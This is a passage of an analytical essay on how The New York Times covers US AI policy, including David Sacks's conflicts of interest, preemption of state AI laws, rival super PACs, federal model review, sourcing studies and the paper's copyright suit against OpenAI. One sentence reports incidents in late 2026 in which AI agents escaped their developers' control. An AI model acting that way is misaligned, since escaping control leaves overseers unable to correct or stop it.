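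The reporters counted 708 technology investments in his financial disclosures, including those held through his firm, Craft Ventures. At least 449 were in companies with ties to AI. Only 11 of the 449 are listed as AI interests in the waiver, and the other 438 are listed as software or hardware companies. The Times counted the 438 as tied to AI because they promote AI products on their websites or, in 41 cases, have "AI" in their names.

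The count therefore depends on a broad definition. By 2025 a great many software companies advertised AI features, and someone who owns part of one does not always have much to gain from AI policy. The waiver partly supports the Times, because in it the White House conceded that many of these companies were likely to use AI in a material way in future. A bigger weakness is that the disclosures do not give the value of the remaining stakes, so the 449 could be worth a fortune or could be mostly small investments.

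The rest of the evidence concerns particular decisions. Jessica Hoffman, Sacks's spokeswoman, answered most of the points, and The Times printed her answers alongside them.

| What the Times reported | The reply |
| --- | --- |
| Sacks worked to lift limits on Nvidia's foreign sales and struck a deal to send 500,000 chips, mostly Nvidia's, to the United Arab Emirates. Analysts thought Nvidia could make up to $200 billion. | Hoffman said that none of his holdings benefited. Nvidia said that its main contact on foreign sales was the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. |
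| He promoted a law on stablecoins, cryptocurrencies designed to keep a price of $1. Craft owns 7.8 per cent of BitGo, which serves companies that issue them. At BitGo's 2023 valuation the stake would be worth over $130 million. | Hoffman said that the law contained no specific benefit for BitGo. |
| He helped draft the administration's AI Action Plan, which promoted military drones, and has stakes in drone makers. One of them, Anduril, later announced a $159 million Army contract for night vision goggles. | Anduril said that its relationship with the Army was older than the plan. Hoffman called the military section an "obvious idea". |
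| His podcast, *All-In*, asked sponsors for $1 million each for access to a private reception and other events at an AI summit with Trump. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, prevented the podcast from being the only host. | Hoffman said that the podcast lost money on the summit and that no such reception took place. |

The reporters had seen the sponsorship proposal. They relied on unnamed people for their accounts of the White House arguments over chips, including five for the export rules.

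Hoffman called the conflict of interest narrative "false" and said that government service had cost Sacks money. Sacks dismissed the article as a "nothing burger" and said that its anecdotes did not support the headline, according to *New report examines how David Sacks might profit from Trump administration role*. He was partly right. The headline describes Sacks as "benefiting himself", but in the text the reporters wrote that he had "positioned himself to personally benefit" and that the filings made it difficult to tell whether he had profited. The evidence that his friends benefited is stronger, most clearly for Nvidia. But an official can have a conflict of interest without making a profit, so the lack of a proven gain does not refute the main charge. Kathleen Clark, a scholar of government ethics, called the documents "sham ethics waivers" in an interview carried by Michigan Public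 (2025), and Public Citizen's *David Sacks’ Financial Conflicts Mean He Can No Longer Credibly Serve* demanded his resignation. Fortune (2025) reported that Altman was among the technology leaders who defended Sacks.

The article does not mention state AI laws, although Bloomberg had already identified Sacks as a leader of the campaign against them. Its closest reference is a remark that he had pushed to remove "government obstacles facing A.I. companies". The omission matters because laws like Colorado's apply to ordinary businesses that use AI, and an investor in hundreds of software companies has a more obvious interest in blocking those laws than in chip exports to the Gulf.

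### The December order and the March framework

With Congress unwilling to override state AI laws, Trump signed an executive order against them on 11 December 2025. The Times's report on the signing, *Trump Signs Executive Order to Neuter State A.I. Laws* (2025), described the order in its first sentence as an attempt to neuter state laws and "a win for tech companies that have lobbied against regulation". Bloomberg Government's *Trump Signs Order Seeking to Limit State-Level AI Regulation* (2025) also called it a win for the industry.

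The word "neuter" in the Times headline fits what Trump wanted better than what he could do, because a president cannot repeal a state law. Outside the headline, the Times did write that the order "aims to" neuter the laws. Trump told the attorney general to set up a task force to sue states, and threatened to cut their federal funding. Four days later, the law firm Gibson Dunn's *President Trump’s Latest Executive Order on AI Seeks to Preempt State Laws* (2025) advised clients that the practical effect would probably be limited for some time and that companies should expect states to keep passing and enforcing AI laws. Axios' *Trump signs executive order targeting state AI laws* (2025) explained that Trump had asked his staff to draft a single federal framework for Congress, but the Times reported his statement that the order itself would create one.

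The Times introduced the patchwork argument by writing that Trump had "criticized the state laws for generating a confusing patchwork of regulations". This attributes the argument to Trump, but "criticized for" suggests that the laws did cause confusion, which opponents disputed. The argument is weakest for laws on frontier models, since few states had passed any and New York was about to copy much of California's. It is stronger for a small company that sells hiring or lending software in many states with different rules on bias.

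On 20 March 2026 the White House sent Congress its AI framework, which called for preempting state AI laws, along with other contentious measures. Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Framework Will Supercharge Work—for Lobbyists* (2026) predicted a lobbying boom, with the parties at odds in an election year. In June, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, drafted a bill that would preempt state laws for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported a safety group's complaint that the draft did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI".

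Three years is a large retreat from ten, and by then the two sides were closer on the principle of preemption than their language suggested. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who leads the main political group on the safety side, has called it "a natural part of our constitutional order" if it comes with a comprehensive federal law. The two sides still disagreed about how strong that law had to be.

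### Super PACs on both sides

Both sides were also raising money to elect congressional candidates who agreed with them. Leading the Future, a super PAC backed by Andreessen Horowitz and by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, started in August 2025 with plans to spend more than $100 million. Its first target was Alex Bores, a sponsor of New York's RAISE Act who was running for Congress.

In November the Times reported that a rival network was forming under Carson, according to Gizmodo's *There's an AI Industry Civil War Brewing in D.C*. Safety advocates, Anthropic employees of all ranks and donors loosely tied to effective altruism had been discussing how to counter Leading the Future. They hoped to raise about $50 million at first and had joked about calling themselves "z16a", a play on Andreessen Horowitz's nickname, a16z. The Times expected money from Anthropic's executives and staff but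 not from the company. However, Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026) reported that Anthropic itself gave $20 million to Carson's group, Public First, in February 2026.

The Times was more even-handed here than in its August 2024 article on SB 1047, because its readers could now learn who was funding each side.

Theodore Schleifer, one of the five reporters on the Sacks investigation, wrote in 2026 that the groups had spent nearly $24 million and that their fight was "effectively a proxy war" between Anthropic and OpenAI. OpenAI answered that it had not donated to any super PAC and that its executives had acted personally. Pixel Envy's *Powerful A.I. Super PACs Duel Over U.S. Midterm Elections*, which quotes Schleifer's report, calls that distinction "wafer-thin" because Brockman was a major funder and OpenAI's head of global affairs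 had encouraged the group's creation.

The metaphor still fits Anthropic better than OpenAI. Anthropic gave company money, whereas Leading the Future also depended on Andreessen Horowitz, an investment firm with interests of its own. Employees did not divide neatly by company, either. Staff at OpenAI and Google, as well as Anthropic, gave to the safety side's super PAC, and Amodei gave it $1 million, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* calculated that the safety super PACs had received at least $5.5 million from undisclosed donors other than Anthropic, through a nonprofit that declined to name them.

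The two sides opposed each other in the June Democratic primary for a Manhattan seat. Fortune (2026) reported that safety groups spent $19 million supporting Bores and Leading the Future spent $8 million opposing him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, whom neither side had backed with large sums. Lasher told both companies that he would not take his cues from them.

### Federal review of new models

On 4 May 2026 the Times reported that the White House was considering an executive order to create a working group of officials and technology executives, and perhaps a formal government review of new models. Tripp Mickle, who had worked on the Sacks article, wrote the report with Julian E. Barnes, Sheera Frenkel and Dustin Volz, citing unnamed officials and people briefed on the talks. The reporters also learned that the White House had described some of the plans to Anthropic, Google and OpenAI the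 week before, according to Bloomberg Government's *White House Weighs AI Working Group, Model Testing, NYT Reports* (2026).

This was a surprising turn for an administration that had revoked Biden's order on its first day. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* attributed the change to Mythos, an Anthropic model that was unusually good at finding ways to break into software. The column's author co-hosts a Times podcast and is engaged to an Anthropic employee. Officials regarded Mythos as a security risk and also wanted to use it. Yet the Pentagon had declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk" two months earlier, after the company would not agree to let the military use its technology for all lawful purposes.

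At first, events supported the report. The next day Google, Microsoft and xAI said they would give the government early access to their models. On 6 May Kevin Hassett, Trump's chief economic adviser, said publicly that officials were studying an order under which companies would release models once they had "been proven safe, just like an FDA drug" (Bloomberg Government, *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says*, 2026).

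That evening Wiles wrote on X that the government was "not in the business of picking winners and losers". *White House distances itself from tighter AI regulation* (2026) attributed the post to worry about mixed signals. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported that by August the administration had a voluntary review framework for companies, which the White House did not plan to publish. The Times had been careful to describe a plan under discussion, but some retellings were less careful. AFP's *White House weighs vetting AI models before public release* (2026) said the administration was considering *requiring* oversight, and no requirement followed.

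The outcome also weakened the case for preemption. Trump had defended his December order by saying that companies needed "a central source of approval". But the review is optional and its rules are secret. States have little reason to drop their own laws when they cannot check what would replace them.

### The dispute in late 2026

In September 2026 the heads of several AI companies called for slower development after incidents in which AI agents had escaped their developers' control. Sacks, who by June had stepped back from daily work at the White House, called the alarm a political ploy. Hallas (2026) reports in *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* that he suggested the resignation of Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon, which had set off the debate, was "orchestrated". His suspicion resembles Schaake's warning to Kang about established companies in June 2023,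 but this time it came from a presidential ally who wanted fewer rules.

On 29 September many of the same executives signed an accord with Trump at the White House, accepting voluntary safety standards. The standards were only morally binding, according to CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls* (2026). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Three days later, Gold (2026) noted in *The AI industry balances Trump and a changing Washington* that the executives were already preparing for a Democratic Congress.

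Democrats won the midterm elections in November. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expected the patchwork of state laws to survive but thought a federal standard and tougher oversight had become possible. The states have kept legislating. Rhode Island passed safeguards for chatbots in June, and Massachusetts has been considering a safety bill that may be stronger than the laws in California, New York and Illinois, according to PYMNTS's *States Defy Washington, Tech Lobby as Voter Backlash Fuels AI Regulation*. Jeremy Kudon, whose industry group had lobbied for the ten-year moratorium, said state lawmakers took more interest in AI as polls showed growing opposition to it.

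## Whom the paper quotes, and what its critics say

Hanna Barakat, a researcher at The Maybe, a firm that studies the politics of technology, counted the people quoted and mentioned in a sample of the Times's AI articles from January to March 2024. In *Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence*, Barakat (2024) found that 67 per cent of the people quoted worked for commercial technology companies, as did 61 per cent of those mentioned. In *Selective Perspectives*, she put the share of civil society organisations, such as charities and campaign groups, at 6 per cent of those quoted and 3.5 per cent of those mentioned. Politicians, academics and everyone else made up the other 27 per cent of people quoted. Her essay does not give the number of articles, so readers cannot judge how far a few long pieces about one company might have shifted the percentages.

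### "Outside" experts

Barakat also found that when reporters cited "experts" on what a product could do, they usually meant people in the industry, whereas one article called a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, an "outside expert". Academics and campaigners tended to appear as sceptics, whatever they had argued. She quotes a sentence about competition with China in which unnamed "civil society groups and academics" warn that the rivalry could hurt efforts to regulate AI.

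The China sentence supports her point well, because it comes from a policy story and does not name the people who disagree. The Berkeley example is weaker, because newspapers ordinarily use "outside expert" to mean someone with no stake in the company under discussion, and many readers would trust the professor more for it.

The sample covers all AI news, including a report on X's failed lawsuit against an anti-hate research group and an article on chatbots in schools, so policy articles may differ. Kang's June 2023 account of Altman's lobbying quoted more members of Congress than technology executives. But three of the five people quoted in the August 2024 article on SB 1047 were investors or entrepreneurs, which is close to Barakat's figure. Determining the share for policy reporting would require a separate count.

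Reporters also quote people without endorsing them. When Brad Smith of Microsoft told Kang that he and Altman read each other's drafts, his words were evidence of coordinated lobbying. The reporters who investigated David Sacks printed denials from Nvidia and Anduril, which a count like Barakat's would record as industry voices. Fairness to companies can explain a large number of quotations from executives, but it can't explain why civil society, which includes people who campaign against those companies, accounts for only 6 per cent.

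The Times may not be unusual in how often it quotes industry. The Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* cites a 2018 study of British coverage in which 33 per cent of the individual sources came from industry, almost twice academia's share. Barakat's figure for industry is double that, but she studied another country six years later, after a few companies had come to dominate the technology.

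### Tone

*Disappointment or hype?* (Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen, 2026) measured the tone of 208 articles from the Times, The Washington Post and The Wall Street Journal. Three graduate students coded each article by whether it emphasised AI's benefits or its costs, which included risks and technical failings. Of the 60 Times articles, 43 per cent emphasised costs and 38 per cent benefits, a difference of three articles. The Journal was much more positive, with 27 per cent emphasising costs and 58 per cent benefits, and the Post was somewhat more negative than the Times.

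Vicsek and colleagues then sorted the articles from all three newspapers by whether the people cited had a stake in the AI product under discussion.

| People cited | Articles | Mainly benefits | Mainly costs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Only people with a stake in the product | 52 | 71% | 21% |
| People with a stake, and others | 115 | 46% | 32% |
| Nobody with a stake | 41 | 12% | 71% |

Their category is better than Barakat's for judging bias because it includes university researchers who are building the system they describe. A professor can be as partial to her own invention as a salesman is to his product, and a former Google employee may be one of the company's harshest critics. But the table does not prove that the sources set the tone, because a reporter writing a cheerful story about a new product is also more likely to call only the people who made it.

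Times journalists were the most likely to add criticism of their own. Of their articles that cited only people with a stake, 38 per cent still emphasised costs, compared with 7 per cent at the Journal. The three papers had only 52 such articles between them, so these percentages are based on small numbers.

All 208 articles date from July 2021 to June 2022, before ChatGPT, when the debate over frontier models had barely begun. Only a few mentioned a threat to humanity's existence, and activists appeared in eight. Of the 35 articles citing officials or politicians, 63 per cent emphasised AI's drawbacks, which may be the most useful figure for policy reporting. If that pattern continued after ChatGPT's release, the paper's Washington coverage is probably more critical of AI than its coverage as a whole.

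*Less hype, more drama*, a University of Manchester paper by João Magalhães and Rik Smit in the journal Digital Journalism, covers a later period, from June 2020 to September 2023, which includes the Altman hearing. Magalhães and Smit examined the Times, the Dutch newspaper De Volkskrant and Brazil's Folha de S.Paulo, and found the coverage more critical than the usual complaints about hype suggest. All three newspapers compared AI to nuclear weapons or climate change, and depicted struggles over it among governments, companies, experts and citizens. But the journalists also treated AI's arrival as certain, with only its course still open, a pattern they call "open-ended technological inevitability".

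Magalhães thinks this served the interests of the big technology companies, and that journalists should have given more space to people calling for "radical resistance". One can accept the finding without agreeing about what journalists should have done. The finding also fits with Barakat's, since a reporter can be critical of the companies and still quote mostly people who assume that the technology will spread. In Kang's report on the Altman hearing, for example, the call for limits on police use came from a critic who was not there.

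### Too friendly, too hostile

Many of the paper's named critics think it is too close to the industry, and they mostly criticize its columnists. Gary Marcus, who testified beside Altman in 2023, objected to an essay in which Kevin Roose described building software with AI tools. In *Decoding (and debunking) Hard Fork’s Kevin Roose*, he wrote that much of this work felt to him "like marketing for big tech" and strengthened the "tech oligarchs". In *Selective Perspectives*, Barakat quotes Abeba Birhane, an AI researcher at the Mozilla Foundation, who was harsher and said that reporters in general "end up becoming a PR machine".

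In March 2025 the Times columnist Ezra Klein reported that "person after person", from AI labs and government, had told him artificial general intelligence was about to arrive. Roose warned soon afterwards that almost everyone was underestimating it. The Columbia Journalism Review (CJR, 2025) interviewed the journalist Max Read about these claims as part of the "AI hype cycle". The labs raise money on the expectation of rapid progress, so Klein's column has the same sourcing problem as the news reports.

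Roose has answered such critics, though not Marcus in particular. "You can't be a serious critic," he wrote on Bluesky, "if you're in denial about how useful it is." Defector's *Toward A Theory Of Kevin Roose* grants that this is true in a narrow sense but accuses him of using it to bring in a set of larger claims. In *The A.I. backlash backlash*, Read quotes Roose's complaint that he faces a "social penalty for taking AGI progress seriously".

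Roose has been closer to right than Marcus about how capable the technology would become. By September 2026, the United States (2026) could cite in a court brief an OpenAI model that had disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry. But being right about the pace of progress does not answer Marcus's other complaint, about who gains from such essays, or show that a columnist has paid enough attention to the people that progress harms.

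Techdirt's *If You’re Going To Defend AI And Whine About Its Critics* makes that charge against a Times article on why the public dislikes AI. The article did not try to explain the hostility until its 38th paragraph, and then mentioned mainly the noise, disruption and secrecy of data centres. Techdirt's writer blamed a need to "protect access to corporate power". It is fair to criticise the Times for leaving the explanation so late, but the motive is a guess, and it fits badly with the newspaper's decision to assign five reporters to the business interests of the president's AI adviser.

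Barakat also objects to the paper's vocabulary. In her sample, "chatbot" or "chatbots" appeared 180 times, while "large language models" and "natural language processing", the technologies behind chatbots, appeared fewer than 20 times. She argues that vague words help preserve the developers' power. This is the least persuasive part of her analysis, since "chatbot" is a plain name for the thing most readers use. Borrowed language matters more when it contains a policy argument, as "patchwork" does in the dispute over state laws.

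Safety advocates complain instead that the paper treats them as a curiosity. The complaint goes back to a 2021 article by Cade Metz about the blog Slate Star Codex and its readers. Many of those readers were rationalists, members of a loose community devoted to clear reasoning that took up the dangers of AI early. The blogger, Scott Alexander, had deleted the site after learning that the Times would print his real name. Reason's *What The New York Times' Hit Piece on Slate Star Codex Says* argued that the article misinformed readers. In 2024, Metz and Kang traced SB 1047 to San Francisco's "AI salons".

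Alexander therefore had strong reason to attack that passage, and he didn't dispute it, which is good evidence that it was accurate. The complaint about emphasis still holds, because the article labels the two sides unevenly. Techdirt's writer makes almost the opposite complaint, that such stories focus too much on the "doomer narrative" and neglect harms that are already happening. Both complaints can be right, since a newspaper can give a group plenty of space and still present it as strange.

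People in the technology industry have long considered the press hostile. Wallace (2021), in *Tech vs. Journalism*, described a Silicon Valley that felt picked on by "woke" journalists "who can't code", and reporters who felt picked on by thin-skinned billionaires. His opening example is a Times investigation of how the cryptocurrency company Coinbase treated its Black employees. On Complex Systems' *Reporting on tech with Kelsey Piper*, host Patrick McKenzie, who once worked in a technology company's public relations department, discussed the same "sometimes frosty" relationship. Sacks's dismissal of the 2025 investigation fits the industry's long-held view of the press. OpenAI more specifically accuses the Times of using its news pages to help it win a lawsuit.

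### The suit against OpenAI and Microsoft

The Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft for copyright infringement on 27 December 2023. Its lawyers believe that its articles were among the biggest sources of copyrighted text used to build ChatGPT, according to NPR's *Judge allows New York Times copyright case against OpenAI to go forward* (2025). The companies rely on fair use, a doctrine that allows some copying without permission. Courts weigh the purpose of the use, the nature of the original work, how much of it the defendant copied, and the effect on the original's market.

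A federal judge narrowed the case in 2025 but let the main claims proceed, and in September 2026 all three parties asked for a ruling without a trial. Axios' *Historic NYT v. OpenAI copyright battle heats up* (2026) sets out the arguments. OpenAI cites two 2025 decisions from California, which held that training on copyrighted books was fair use because it was transformative, meaning that it used the material for a new purpose. The Times disputes that. It also argues that the writers who sued in those cases had not shown that the models' output competed with their work, while ChatGPT's output does compete with its journalism. Rijo's *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (2026) reported that the publishers, who assert rights in 10.8 million works, were still waiting for a decision in early November.

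The suit overlaps with AI policy. Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan* reported in March 2025 that OpenAI had told the White House the race with China would be "effectively over" if American companies lost fair use, and that Meta wanted Trump to declare training on copyrighted work lawful by executive order. Kang covered the companies' requests that month, and the change in the law they sought could have damaged her employer's case.

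The Times discloses the suit in a bracketed sentence, often in the middle of an article. OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit* reproduces several versions. In August 2024 the Times wrote that it had sued "for copyright infringement of news content". By November 2025 it was writing "claiming copyright infringement" and adding that the companies denied the claims, which is fairer. OpenAI accepts that disclosures are common but objects to how prominent these are, and regards them as legal argument inside news stories.

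That objection is weak because readers need to know about a conflict of interest while they read about the company. Platformer puts its own disclosure of the suit at the top of the column. Axios, which has a licensing deal with OpenAI, puts that disclosure at the end, where readers are more likely to miss it. One of OpenAI's examples does show a real gap, but a different one from the one OpenAI complains about. In December 2025, the copyright disclosure followed a passage on how OpenAI protects users' private information, but it did not mention that The Times was then demanding 20 million ChatGPT conversations as evidence in the same suit.

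There is no good evidence that the suit has changed the paper's policy reporting. Kang wrote of Altman's "lobbying blitz" six months before the Times sued. In August 2024 she and Metz wrote of an "about-face" by the whole industry, including Google and Meta, which were not defendants. In Barakat's sample, which begins within days of the filing, OpenAI was still one of the two organisations the Times mentioned most. But none of the three studies can settle the matter, because none compares coverage of the defendants with coverage of their rivals before and after the suit.

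Any effect of the Times's own interests on its coverage would be more likely to appear in its choice of stories than in its wording. OpenAI alleges that the Times barely covered the two Californian rulings, which hurt the Times's case, and lists other outlets that reported them fully, but it gives no count of the Times's articles. The list includes The Wall Street Journal, whose owner, News Corp, is among more than 20 publishers with OpenAI partnerships, so at least one newspaper in the comparison has an interest of its own. The Times's interests are also mixed. OpenAI points out that Times journalists used its technology for a Pulitzer-winning story, and the paper's chief executive discussed its editorial uses of AI in Stratechery's *An Interview with New York Times CEO Meredith Kopit Levien*.

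The conflict of interest grew in September 2026, when the Trump administration took OpenAI's side in court. It argued that a mistaken ruling on fair use would end up "hindering American prosperity and economic mobility". The Times's disclosures in 2024 and 2025 named only the companies. The paper now has reason to mention its suit in articles about the administration's AI policy, even those that don't mention OpenAI or Microsoft.
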